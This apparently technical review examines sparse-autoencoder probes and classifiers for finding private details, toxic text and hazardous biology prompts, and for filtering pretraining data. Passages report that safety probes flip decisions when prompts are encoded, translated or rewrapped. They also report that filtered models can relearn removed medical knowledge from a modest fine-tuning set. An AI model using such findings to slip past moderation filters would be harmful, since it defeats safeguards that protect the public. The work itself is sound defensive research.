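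A few labelled examples can make up for a lot of this. Uppala fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, which overtook Privacy Filter after about 100 labelled examples on customer-support text in French, German and Spanish, and after about 500 on the English AI4Privacy set. On the medical text it needed about 1,000 and never got more than slightly ahead. However, Uppala scored XLM-RoBERTa more leniently. Any overlap with the right answer counted as a hit, whereas Privacy Filter had to match the boundaries, so XLM-RoBERTa would probably need more examples to overtake it under the same scoring rules.

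Graehl compared several published systems with his own tagger on text annotated by people. His tagger is a large XLM-RoBERTa fine-tuned on labels from both language models and people. On test sets in seven languages, it reached an F1 of 88.2, compared with 69.1 for GLiNER2 (the strongest published tagger he tested), 61.4 for Presidio, and 37.0 for the best of five versions of Privacy Filter. A hit required at least 80% overlap, which is stricter than Goodfire's partial match and looser than its exact match. The open language models he tried, all small enough to run on one 96-gigabyte graphics processor, were less accurate than his tagger and at least 30 times slower.

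These gaps arise partly because the systems differ in what they are meant to remove. Graehl's test sets include entity types that some rival systems have no label for, and only GLiNER2 was not penalised for missing them. Privacy Filter is meant to leave public figures' names in place, so it scores lower on any test set that counts every name. Adding the human-annotated collections to the training data raised Graehl's score by ten points on the human-annotated tests, but made essentially no difference on text labelled by language models. The gain therefore seems to come from learning how those annotators draw boundaries and choose categories, which is of little use to a developer with a different policy.

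The same problem appears in medicine. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes a system for removing identities from clinical notes and compares it with six open taggers trained on other kinds of text. On two collections of notes, the six taggers found between 18% and 51% of the private details. They missed some because the test required separate labels for doctors and patients, and the taggers had only one label for people. With doctors and patients combined, the six found between 40% and 82% of the names, while the specialised system found 91% in one collection and 84% in the other.

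None of these comparisons includes an SAE probe, and Goodfire's 96% can't be ranked against them because it comes from different messages, categories and scoring rules. Goodfire's own test against DeBERTa, in which both methods learned from synthetic data, is still the closest to a direct comparison. For web text, a tagger trained on real pages, like Graehl's, would be a fairer baseline.

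## How well do they find toxic, harmful and hazardous text?

Toxic and hazardous text has no regular form that a pattern could match. A threat need not contain a swear word, and a question about a dangerous pathogen may come from a patient who has just recovered from it. A classifier has to respond to the text's meaning, so a language model's activations should help more here than they did with addresses. The published tests partly support this, but they use prompts and existing toxic-language datasets. None of the tests discussed below runs a classifier on web pages.

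### Prompts about biological weapons

In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported preliminary results on classifiers that separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several synthetic sets and one human-written set. They used two reader models, an 18-layer research model and the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million latents. The SAE probe and the activation probe were both logistic regressions, but the SAE probe used an L1 penalty and the activation probe used an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero.

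With max-pooling, the SAE probe on the smaller model matched or slightly beat the activation probe on the synthetic sets. On Claude 3 Sonnet, max-pooled latents gave the best results on synthetic prompts, but raw activations did slightly better on human-written prompts. Goodfire found the reverse with Rakuten, where the SAE probe had its clearest lead on real messages. The results may differ because Goodfire labelled single tokens, which avoided any overfitting caused by max-pooling. Bricken and colleagues found quirks in their training prompts that a classifier could overfit to. But the difference on human-written prompts was small and came from only one set, so it isn't strong evidence that either probe is better on real prompts.

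The SAE probe had a larger advantage over the activation probe when prompts were translated or encoded. Bricken and colleagues converted the prompts in one of the synthetic sets into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On the converted prompts, the SAE probe reached an AUC of 0.96 and the activation probe 0.90. They also give an example in which a biology student asks about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The activation probe classified the question differently in ordinary spelling and in text-message shorthand, while the SAE probe still correctly labelled the shorthand version as harmless.

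A plausible explanation is that some latents respond to a concept however it is written. A head that relies on a few such latents has less opportunity to learn the spelling and wording of harmful prompts in standard English, whereas a head on raw activations can give weight to any direction that separates the training examples, including directions that encode spelling or language.

An AUC of 0.96 is still too low for a usable filter. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width, the SAE probe would have to flag about 20% of the harmless texts to catch 95% of the harmful ones, and the activation probe about 43%. In the earlier example, where one document in a thousand was hazardous, a false-positive rate of 1% gave a precision of only 9%. On text this far from the training data, either probe could at best serve as a first stage that clears some documents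 and passes the rest to a slower classifier.

### What the SAE has to see in training

The 0.96 figure came from an SAE trained on a mixture that was 90% biology. Oversampling helps because an SAE has a limited number of latents, and training puts them where they most reduce the average reconstruction error. A rare concept contributes very little to that average. Alibaba Cloud reports in its release note that it trained the Qwen SAEs on half a billion tokens of pretraining text. A concept that occurs on one token in ten million would appear about 50 times in that much text, probably too few for it to get its own latent. Oversampling makes the concept more common without making the dictionary larger. But the extra biology in the Anthropic experiments was synthetic, so some of the new latents may have specialised in the style of synthetic prompts, which would explain why oversampling did not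 help on the human-written set.

Oversampling also has a drawback. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE for the chat version of Llama 3 8B and several attempts to train it on a broader mixture of text. The broader mixtures produced more varied latents, but also far more that were dead or almost never active. Goodfire suspects that each concept got too little training because the same amount of data had to cover more concepts. A developer who wants hazard latents alongside general ones may therefore need more training text in total, not just a different mixture.

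Consistent chat formatting matters for a related reason. When Bricken and colleagues added the missing human and assistant markers to the classifier's examples, the SAE probe clearly improved. A reader model trained on marked conversations produces unusual activations when the markers are missing, and the SAE lacks good latents for activations that were rare in its training data.

Goodfire offers a more specific explanation. It found that latents learned from ordinary web text transferred poorly to chat, and conjectures that many of the latents that influence a chat model's behaviour fire on the markers. Goodfire judged its latents by how well they steered the model, so its results are only indirect evidence about classification. Consistent markers also helped the activation probes in the Anthropic experiments, which suggests that part of the problem comes from the reader model, not the SAE.

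### A toxicity filter with no trained head

The toxicity filter in *Qwen-Scope* consists of a handful of unweighted latents. The Qwen Team built and tested it on a public collection of toxic and clean texts in 13 languages: English, Russian, Ukrainian, German, Spanish, Amharic, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Italian, French, Tatar and Japanese. Each language has about 5,000 examples, half of them toxic. For each language, the team used 4,000 examples to choose latents and kept 1,000 for testing. The reader models were Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B.

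A latent counts as firing on a text if its activation is above zero on any token. Every latent $f$ then gets a score, which is the difference between how often it fires on toxic texts and how often it fires on clean ones:

$$\Delta_f = \Pr(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - \Pr(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

A latent that fires on 85% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones scores 0.80. The developer ranks a layer's latents by this score, keeps the top one, two, five or ten, and flags any text that activates at least one of them. The method doesn't use latent descriptions, so missing or misleading descriptions don't affect its results.

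On English text, this rule reached an F1 above 0.90 with both reader models. The best layers were in the middle and later parts of the models, and using more than the first few latents helped very little. Toxicity therefore seems to be concentrated in far fewer latents than private details were in the study by Härle and colleagues, although that study's less sparse SAE may explain some of the difference.

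The F1 needs some unpacking before a developer can use it. Let $p$ be the share of toxic texts that the rule flags and $q$ the share of clean texts that it flags. On a test set with equal numbers of both,

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p+q}.$$

Flagging every text gives $p = q = 1$ and an F1 of 0.67, so the baseline is 0.67 rather than zero. An F1 of 0.90 could mean that the rule catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, or catches 82% and wrongly flags none. In a corpus where 1% of texts are toxic, precision would be about 8% in the first case and 100% in the second. *Qwen-Scope* does not give the two rates separately in its text, so we can't tell from the F1 alone how much clean text the filter would remove.

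The rule flags a text after one weak activation on any token, so the false-positive rate would probably be higher on long web pages unless the developer required a stronger activation.

The score of 0.90 is also slightly optimistic, because it comes from whichever layer did best on the test set. The effect is likely to be small, because the developers found that the layer containing the latent with the highest $\Delta_f$ is usually the best layer or close to it, and they can pick that layer without the test set.

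The method still needs labelled examples, even though it trains no classifier head and Alibaba Cloud promotes it as a labelling tool that needs no additional training. The developer has to know which of the 4,000 selection texts are toxic, just as for a logistic regression. The method's main advantage may be that it needs few labels. With a tenth of the toxic examples, or about 200 per language, the filter kept about 99% of its F1, averaged over the 13 languages.

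*Qwen-Scope* presents this efficiency as a reason to use latents instead of training another classifier, but it does not train another classifier on the same 200 examples for comparison. Its toxicity experiments compare only different layers, languages and numbers of latents, without testing an activation probe, a fine-tuned text classifier or an LLM judge. They show that a simple rule on latents works well on English test data, but not that it works better than these alternatives.

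### Toxicity in other languages

Labelled examples of abuse are much easier to find in English than in Tatar or Amharic, so it would help if a filter built from English examples worked in other languages. The Qwen Team chose latents using English texts and applied them unchanged to the other twelve languages. The latents transferred well to several European languages, including Russian and French, but poorly to Arabic and Chinese, and worst of all to Amharic. The larger reader model did better and was more consistent. *Qwen-Scope* reports these scores by language only in charts.

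A variant of the rule helped with harder languages. It takes the best latent from each of several layers and flags a text if any of them fires. It helped most where no single layer had a strong toxicity latent.

Gallifant and colleagues give exact figures for five languages from the same collection. They trained a logistic regression on all the latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, either on examples in the test language or on English ones. They also compared the twenty most important latents of the English classifier with those of each other classifier. Their overlap scores work out to roughly these numbers of shared latents:

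| Test language | F1, trained on the same language | F1, trained on English | Top-20 latents shared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.969 | – | – |
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 8 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 7 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 4 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 2 |

The English classifier transfers better to languages that share more top latents with English. It is of little use for Chinese. Transfer was slightly better with the instruction-tuned version of the reader model, which scored 0.903 for Russian and 0.792 for Spanish, but still only 0.599 for Chinese.

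When Gallifant and colleagues translated the texts into English first, none of the transfer scores in the table changed by more than 0.003. This suggests that the poor transfer has some cause other than latents being tied to particular languages, since translation should have helped if the English classifier had failed only because it could not handle Chinese. Perhaps annotators working in different languages had different ideas of what counts as toxic, or drew their texts from different kinds of source. Translation may also have softened the insults. A difference in labels would fit the Qwen results too, since the English latents transferred badly even though a Qwen model presumably processes Chinese well.

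For a multilingual corpus, a few hundred labelled examples in each language may therefore be more useful than a large English set. Labelling in each language also lets the developer decide what counts as toxic there, instead of applying an English filter's standard by default.

Gallifant and colleagues compared SAE probes with activation probes on multilingual toxicity tests and found that their average scores were almost equal. On the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the SAE probe had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.794, and the activation probe had 0.792. On the early layer, the activation probe scored 0.772 and the SAE probe scored 0.759. In another comparison, which varied the amount of training data, the SAE probe scored about five points higher than the activation probe.

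Even that lead may have little to do with the SAE, because the activation probe used only the last token, while the SAE probe used latents from the whole text. An insult in the first sentence may barely affect the activations at the last token. A fair comparison would also pool the raw activations over all tokens. The study set out to compare interpretable methods and did not include fine-tuned text classifiers.

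They also found that wider dictionaries, which have more latents, gave lower average scores on the safety tasks. Keeping only the ten latents with the largest difference in average activation between the classes lowered scores relatively little. In the instruction-tuned model, ten latents scored 0.72 on the early layer and 0.74 on the middle one, against 0.75 and 0.78 for the full set. This agrees with the Qwen result that a few latents carry most of the information about toxicity.

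### The same request in different packaging

Hazardous text can look different from the training examples, for instance when a forum post quotes it or a web page surrounds it with menus and advertisements. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) measured how much such changes affect SAE latents and the probes built on them.

One study used 1,000 prompts to test 27 public SAEs for eight language models. It altered each prompt in six ways, such as adding irrelevant context, wrapping the request in a different format, or changing the punctuation, and compared the latents before and after. In all 27 SAEs, changing the context or wrapper shifted the latents more than small edits to the wording or punctuation did. The same latents also tended to shift in the same direction each time, so the effect was not simply noise.

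They then trained two linear safety probes on SAE latents, one for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each probe on 1,200 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training moderation tools, and set its threshold on unaltered prompts. On altered prompts, AUC stayed above 0.90 for every kind of alteration, but 4.2% to 9.5% of the probes' decisions changed.

Both can be true because AUC does not depend on the threshold. If a wrapper lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but texts just above the threshold drop below it. A developer who looked only at AUC would not notice the change.

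The errors were fairly predictable. Mei and Ma took the prompts that a probe had originally classified correctly and looked for those it got wrong in at least two of ten altered versions. The distance between the original score and the threshold alone predicted which prompts these were, with an AUC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama. A developer could therefore send texts near the threshold to a second classifier.

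Because the probes are linear, it is also possible to say exactly which latents caused a change. If $x$ is the original text, $x'$ the altered one, and $w_f$ the weight of latent $f$, the score changes by

$$s(x')-s(x)=\sum_f w_f\,\big(z_f(x')-z_f(x)\big).$$

A latent shifts a probe's score only if its activation changes, so one with a modest weight and a large change can distort the score more than one with a large weight and a steady activation. Latents that Mei and Ma selected for large, repeated changes in activation contributed about twice as much on average as those with the largest weights. A developer who inspects only a probe's largest weights could therefore miss the latents that will make it fail.

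Relatively few latents accounted for most of the errors. The Gemma probe had 415 latents with non-zero weights and the Llama probe had 862. Restoring about 20 of them to their original values reversed roughly 72% of the errors on altered prompts. This repair requires the original text, which a developer filtering web pages does not have. But before deployment, the developer could put known hazardous passages into a variety of typical web layouts and check which latents change.

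The main experiments cover only probes on latents, so they do not show whether an activation probe would be more or less stable. The only direct evidence comes from the converted prompts of Bricken and colleagues, on which the SAE probe was more stable. The conversion changed the prompts' language and encoding but not the surrounding context.

The web contains many copies of popular texts, each surrounded by different text, so a filter may flag most copies of a hazardous passage and miss a few. Those few may be enough for a model to learn from. Removing duplicates before filtering would help, as would flagging every copy once the filter has flagged one.

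### Concepts with no latent

All of these methods depend on the SAE having suitable latents. For example, an SAE might have latents for microbiology in general but none for making a pathogen more dangerous. A developer who selects latents by their descriptions would then have to either flag everything that activates the general latents, and lose a lot of ordinary biology, or leave them out and miss the hazardous text. A logistic regression on the latents would do somewhat better because it can combine several loosely related ones, but it would still have less information than an activation probe on the same layer.

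A latent can be missing because the concept was too rare in the SAE's training text, or because the publisher removed the latent. Before Goodfire released a public demonstration of its Llama 3 8B SAE in 2024, it filtered out "a significant portion of harmful features" and offered safety researchers access to them on request. This was a reasonable precaution, because users of the demonstration could steer the model by turning latents up or down, and Goodfire notes that steering can produce jailbreaks.

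Withholding a latent's description, as may have happened with the Goodfire SAE that Jiang and colleagues used, is less of a problem than deleting the latent. If the encoder still computes the latent, only the method based on descriptions fails completely, and a developer with labelled examples can find the latent by comparing how often it fires on harmful and harmless text, as in the Qwen filter. If the publisher has deleted the latent from the encoder, the developer has to train a new SAE or use the raw activations.

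An SAE that handles common hazards well may have no latents for rarer ones. A developer can look for such gaps by running a small set of known hazardous texts, including rare kinds, through the SAE and counting how many activate at least one of the chosen latents. This is a better check than reading the latents' descriptions, because a search for "pathogen" will usually return something even when the SAE has such a gap.

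Latents can also help find gaps in the labelled examples. In a separate experiment, the Qwen Team looked for safety-related latents that no example in a safety training set activated. They then had a language model write prompts for the missing concepts and kept only those that activated the intended latents. The new examples covered 99.74% of the target latents, while sampling from existing data or generating safety-related prompts without a target left substantial gaps.

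The aim was to train a model to refuse harmful requests, not to build a filter. A model trained on 4,000 existing and 4,000 targeted examples handled 77.75% of harmful and harmless test prompts correctly, compared with 71.75% for one trained on 8,000 existing examples. The developer of a hazard filter could add targeted training examples in the same way, but only for concepts that the SAE already represents.

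## Can sparse-autoencoder features label a whole pretraining corpus?

A pretraining corpus can contain trillions of tokens, and an SAE can label them only after the reader model has processed every one. To avoid this, Rathi and Radford applied the SAE to a sample of documents and used the resulting labels to train a much smaller classifier, which then labelled the rest of the corpus. They also trained language models on the filtered text, so their work is the most complete published test of whether SAE-derived labels can keep a model from learning a subject.

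They chose medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show any dangerous ability, even without filtering. They aimed to remove medical text and keep text on biology, the closest field. Their definition of medicine came mostly from the exam questions they would later use to test the models. It includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and disease, but not psychiatry, public health, epidemiology or pregnancy, so even a perfect filter would keep a page on how an epidemic spreads.

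### From latent descriptions to labelled tokens

The reader model was Gemma 2 9B, with a layer-31 Gemma Scope SAE that has about 16,000 latents. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each latent, and Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. Rathi and Radford also automatically scored how well each description matched the passages that activate its latent, and dropped every latent that scored below 0.9. This left 600 medical latents, about 4% of the SAE's latents.

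Dropping weak descriptions matters because they can be common. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports a hand check of 200 random latents from an SAE for a newer and larger Gemma model. For 155 of them, the passages with the highest activations had no coherent theme. The published description was accurate for only 23 of the other 45. That SAE has 16 times as many latents as the smaller one, so the share of good descriptions may differ between them. Even so, a filter that used every latent with "disease" in its description would probably include many that respond to something else.

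The labelling rule has two steps. A token counts as medical if at least two of the 600 latents are active on it at four standard deviations or more above their mean. The label then spreads to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical latent is active at all, and keeps spreading until no more tokens qualify. Here is how the rule would work on a phrase from a nursing manual, with invented numbers:

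| Token | Medical latents strongly active | Medical latents active at all | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| then | 0 | 0 | none |
| insert | 0 | 2 | medical, in the second round of spreading |
| the | 0 | 1 | medical, in the first round |
| catheter | 3 | 9 | medical from the start |
| before | 0 | 1 | medical, in the first round |
| lunch | 0 | 0 | none |

Only "catheter" passes the strict test. The second step then extends the label to the whole instruction "insert the catheter", as intended, but also to "before". Because Gemma processes text from left to right, "insert" and "the" can activate a medical latent only if earlier text in the document already suggested a medical context. If the manual opened with this phrase, the rule would probably miss both words.

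Rathi and Radford require two latents to label a token because the general health latents also fire on text they want to keep, such as biochemistry, and because some latents' descriptions are wrong. One bad latent therefore can't label a token by itself, but it can still help a label spread.

The threshold of four standard deviations is also much stricter for common latents than for rare ones. Suppose that a latent has the value $v$ on a share $p$ of all tokens and is zero on the rest. Its mean is $pv$ and its standard deviation is $v\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the threshold is

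$$v\left(p+4\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right).$$

For a narrow latent that is active on one token in 1,000, the threshold is $0.13v$, so almost any activation passes. For a broad latent that is active on 5% of tokens, it is $0.92v$. If $p$ is above 1/17, the threshold exceeds $v$ and the latent can never pass. Real latents vary in strength, so the cut-off isn't this sharp, but a general health latent would still have to be unusually active to count. Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by looking at the resulting labels.

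### A small classifier for the rest of the corpus

Labelling a whole corpus with SAE features would have meant running a 9-billion-parameter reader model over all of it, which required too much compute for Rathi and Radford. They also cite earlier studies in which SAE probes classified less accurately than simple probes on raw activations, so the SAE might not have been the best labeller even with unlimited compute. They therefore used the SAE to produce token-level labels, which a labelled collection could not supply. They labelled 128,000 documents, about three-quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages. From these they drew 8.2 million training tokens, half medical and half not.

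The small classifier is a linear probe on the activations of two language models, one that predicts text from left to right and one that predicts it from right to left. The probe can therefore use the later context that Gemma lacks. Rathi and Radford trained both models from scratch but did not fine-tune them on the labels. They expected a linear probe to pick up fewer accidental patterns in noisy labels than a fine-tuned model would.

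They tried several models under the probe:

| Model under the probe | F1, validation set | F1, test set |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395M parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| small RoBERTa-style model, 65M | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| forward and backward models, 61M each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| the same, with half the pretraining text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| 113M each | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| 224M each | 0.856 | 0.894 |

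ModernBERT-large is a general-purpose model that uses context from both sides of a token. A pair of purpose-built models beat it with less than a third as many parameters in total, so choosing the right kind of model and text helped more than adding parameters. The test scores are higher than the validation scores, probably because the test set contains only web pages, while most of the validation set comes from academic papers. Rathi and Radford also had each classifier filter exactly 20% of tokens and trained models on the results. The more accurate classifiers made better filters.

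All of these scores measure agreement with the SAE's labels, not with human labels. A classifier that reproduced the SAE labels exactly, mistakes included, would score 1.0. Rathi and Radford know that the labels are noisy and want a classifier that disagrees with them where they are wrong, but each such disagreement lowers its F1. They publish a few labelled passages for readers to judge, but no score against human labels.

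Rathi and Radford report that the final classifier has an 11% error rate. Together with its F1 of 0.894, this implies that about half of the test tokens are medical. Precision would be lower on a pretraining corpus, where a smaller share of tokens would be medical. If that share were 15% and the classifier mislabelled 11% of each class, precision would be about 59%.

### What the filter did to the models

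Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. They left the data unfiltered for some models. For others, they masked medical tokens from the loss, replaced those tokens with a placeholder, or deleted whole medical documents. The document classifier was a probe on the same pair of small models, but its labels came from Claude Sonnet 4 and didn't involve an SAE.

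They express a filter's effect as a slowdown, $C_f/C_b$, where $C_f$ is the compute a filtered model needs to reach the loss on medical text that an unfiltered model reaches with compute $C_b$. The slowdown grew with model size for every filter. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, it was about 7,000 with placeholders and about 30 with document filtering.

These slowdowns can be converted into equivalent model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. A model with $N$ parameters and a slowdown of $s$ should be about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with $N/\sqrt{s}$ parameters. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the equivalent size is about 22 million parameters with placeholders and about 330 million with document filtering.

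The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30 because it relies on an equivalent size of 22 million parameters, extrapolated from the baseline's trend. The smallest model in the main comparison has 61 million. Rathi and Radford also used the SAE labels to remove non-medical tokens from the medical test text, so the loss is averaged over the kind of token that the token filter was built to remove, which may favour that filter.

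Exam questions are a more independent check. With either kind of filter, the largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the unfiltered model did better. Token filtering lowered scores somewhat more than document filtering on the US medical licensing set and on the medical part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects. Its advantage is much smaller here than 7,000 against 30, though scores at chance have no room to fall further.

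The models also gave free-form answers to common health questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times less common. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food and the right bacterium, while the model with masked tokens gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

Filtering did not make the models harder to control on medical questions. This had been a concern because earlier work found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxic text. After some training to refuse health questions, the model with placeholders refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model only has to tell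 familiar text from unfamiliar text. This fits their finding that token-filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

### Filtering tokens or whole documents

Medical text appears across much of the web, often in small amounts. The small classifier finds medical tokens in 77% of documents, and in 37% of documents they make up more than a tenth of the text. The document classifier flags 18% of documents, but the SAE labels only half of the tokens in those as medical. Filtering out the flagged documents therefore removes about one non-medical token for every medical one, and leaves all the medical passages in the other 82% of documents.

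Rathi and Radford compared the two methods by filtering between 3% and 50% of tokens with each and training a 521-million-parameter model on each resulting dataset. Among models with the same loss on medical text, those trained with token filtering had lower loss on biology.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, come closest to a replication. They rebuilt the SAE labels with Gemma 2 9B, this time requiring three latents per token, and tested token filtering on models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. They were mainly interested in a different method, so they set the token filter's strength to match that method rather than the document filter. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to medical and biology questions. The last column shows how much more medical text the token-filtered model needed in later fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered one.

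| Model size | Medical loss, document filter | Medical loss, token filter | Biology loss, document filter | Biology loss, token filter | Fine-tuning text needed, token ÷ document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | +1.39 | +2.39 | +0.49 | +0.80 | 1.26 |
| 224M | +1.24 | +2.47 | +0.30 | +0.61 | 1.51 |
| 521M | +1.37 | +2.61 | +0.40 | +0.72 | 1.50 |
| 1,030M | +1.27 | +3.04 | +0.44 | +1.01 | 2.16 |

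Token filtering was clearly stronger at every model size, even though up to 521 million parameters it removed only 15% of tokens while the document filter removed 20%. But it also damaged biology more, in about the same proportion, with medical loss rising roughly three to four times as much as biology loss under both filters. The results therefore support the claim that token filtering suppresses a subject more strongly. They don't support the claim that it does so more selectively, but they don't refute that claim either, because Glarou and Jaggi did not compare the filters at equal medical loss on these questions. They also suspect that their token labels are noisy.

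Some support comes from a very different setting. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on records of chess games and withheld examples of how to respond to check. When both methods left the same share of replies to check in the data, deleting every game that contained a check delayed learning to respond to check by 78% to 87% as much as masking only the replies. So deleting the surrounding moves as well did not suppress the skill further.

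### How much wrong labels matter

To find out how accurate a filter has to be, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share $r$ of the final classifier's labels before filtering. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, the new error rate is

$$1-a(1-r)-r(1-a).$$

With $a = 0.89$, flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The first few added errors reduced the slowdown most, and the effect levelled off at high error rates, so making a good classifier even more accurate increases the slowdown considerably.

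The chess experiments suggest why. Marosi and Antal derive a formula for how a withheld skill depends on the share $f$ of its examples that remain in the training data. Compared with a model that had every example and is equally good at everything else, the filtered model's odds of responding correctly are multiplied by

$$\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ measures how much the rest of the data teaches the skill. A filter that misses a tenth of the relevant tokens at random has $f = 0.1$. In the chess models, $\tau$ was about 0.15 early in training. A perfect filter would then cut the odds to 13% of their normal value, and one that missed a tenth would cut them to 22%, which is not very different. By the time the models had improved and $\tau$ was about 0.014, the corresponding figures were 1.4% and 11%. The missed tenth now made an eightfold difference. The formula predicted the chess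 results well with no adjustment but needed fitted values in most other domains, so the exact numbers won't carry over to medicine. But if the pattern holds there, a larger model has more to gain from text that a filter misses.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold. This deletes a lot of harmless text, but Rathi and Radford argue that it removes a larger proportion of the medical text, and that a big enough model can learn everything else from what remains. They tested this on models with up to 521 million parameters. In large enough models, aggressive filtering brought them closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere, although it also made them somewhat worse at everything.

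They conclude that even bad classifiers can be effective filters, but they tested this using thresholds on their best classifier. A bad classifier may also miss a whole topic. If the SAE has no latent for some branch of medicine, the labels will consistently omit that branch, and the classifier may learn to score it so low that only an extremely low threshold would catch it. Random flips don't reproduce this problem, because they leave every branch mostly covered.

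Token-level probes can learn from noisy labels. Rathi and Radford trained a weak probe on 13-million-parameter models, had it label new text, and trained a probe on the 224-million-parameter models using only those labels. The larger probe was more accurate than the weak one when the labels were token-level, but consistently less accurate when they were document-level. Rathi and Radford don't explain the difference, but it may be because a document contains many tokens, so a token-level probe has far more examples over which mistakes can average out.

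Developers also have to apply a good classifier from the beginning of training. When Rathi and Radford started masking medical tokens only after 40% of training, the filter was about ten times less effective. A developer who gets better labels halfway through a run can't recover much by applying them to the remaining text.

### Whether the labels need an SAE at all

Rathi and Radford also tried labels from an LLM judge. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents as medical or not, and each token took the label of its sentence or document. They trained probes on these coarse labels, using the 61-million-parameter models, and tested the probes against the SAE's token-level labels. The probes were only slightly worse than one trained on the SAE labels. Language models trained on the filtered text showed the same small difference.

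This result considerably weakens the case for SAEs, because the comparison favoured them. The probes were evaluated against labels from the SAE, which gave an advantage to the probe trained on SAE labels. The SAE labels had also determined which tokens counted towards the medical loss. The coarse labels still came close, and they don't require an SAE, latent descriptions or thresholds chosen by eye. The SAE method needs a language model anyway, to write and sort the descriptions.

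The advantage of filtering with SAE labels grew as the models got larger, but the comparison stopped at 521 million parameters. At the size of a commercial model, the finer labels might be worth the trouble. But a developer who wanted fine labels could also ask a language model to mark the medical words within each sentence, as Graehl did for personal details. Rathi and Radford do not report trying this, so their experiments can't show whether the SAE is the best source of token-level labels or just one that works.

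Labels from a language model are also easy to check against human judgement. Glarou and Jaggi had an open Qwen model label 50,000 documents by majority vote over five attempts. They then labelled 300 others by hand and measured an F1 of 0.89 between the model's labels and their own. People could check SAE labels in the same way, although labelling text word by word takes much longer.

The SAE may be harder to use for real hazards than for medicine. Rathi and Radford note that SAEs for small models might not have varied enough latents for more realistic and difficult domains, and they present coarse labels as the fallback. Medicine had 600 latents available because it is a large subject that fills many web pages.

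### How much a filtered model can relearn

A filter that works on a finished model may stop working once somebody trains the model further. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each of their largest filtered models needed to match the unfiltered model. The token-filtered model with placeholders needed 13 times as much as a model treated with RMU, a method that tries to erase a subject after training by scrambling the model's representation of it. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. Token filtering therefore required almost nine times as much text to undo as document filtering, whereas Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of only 2.16 in a somewhat smaller model.

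Both leads are small in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi's largest token-filtered model, pretrained on roughly 20 billion tokens, caught up after training on about 230,000 tokens of medical papers, the length of a long novel. Catching up on medical text does not make a model a competent doctor, but anyone who can download and fine-tune the model could train it on that much text.

Marosi and Antal argue that this gets easier as models improve, because general progress makes up for the missing examples. Their chess models that had never seen a check still ranked the move actually played above every other legal reply in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on everything. The main thing the filtered models lacked was the rule that a player must respond to check, and they learned it quickly once the examples returned. The team saw a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter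 model after filtering out most of the text about the programming language Rust. They conclude that filtering delays a capability instead of preventing it. A skilled biology model might likewise need few extra examples to learn a hazardous technique, though nobody has tested this.

One response is to train models to get worse at predicting the flagged text, as well as removing it from the normal training data. Glarou and Jaggi did this every 50 training steps, using the most medical of the deleted documents. At 1.03 billion parameters, these models needed about 20 times as much medical text to catch up as models trained with document filtering alone. Models trained with token filtering needed about twice as much as those with document filtering. The method depends even more on good labels than filtering does, because the model learns to get worse at predicting harmless documents that are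 mislabelled. Glarou and Jaggi have not yet combined it with token filtering.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, object to deleting text about dangerous pathogens because it also has legitimate uses. They put a marker in front of hazardous sentences and train the model to refuse hazardous questions unless the marker is present. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 79% to 18%, while average accuracy on general questions fell from 80% to 74%. They choose sentences with a score based on text embeddings and keyword lists, though SAE-derived labels could serve the same purpose. The method suits companies that keep their models on their own servers, but it offers little protection once the weights are public, because the model has learned the material.

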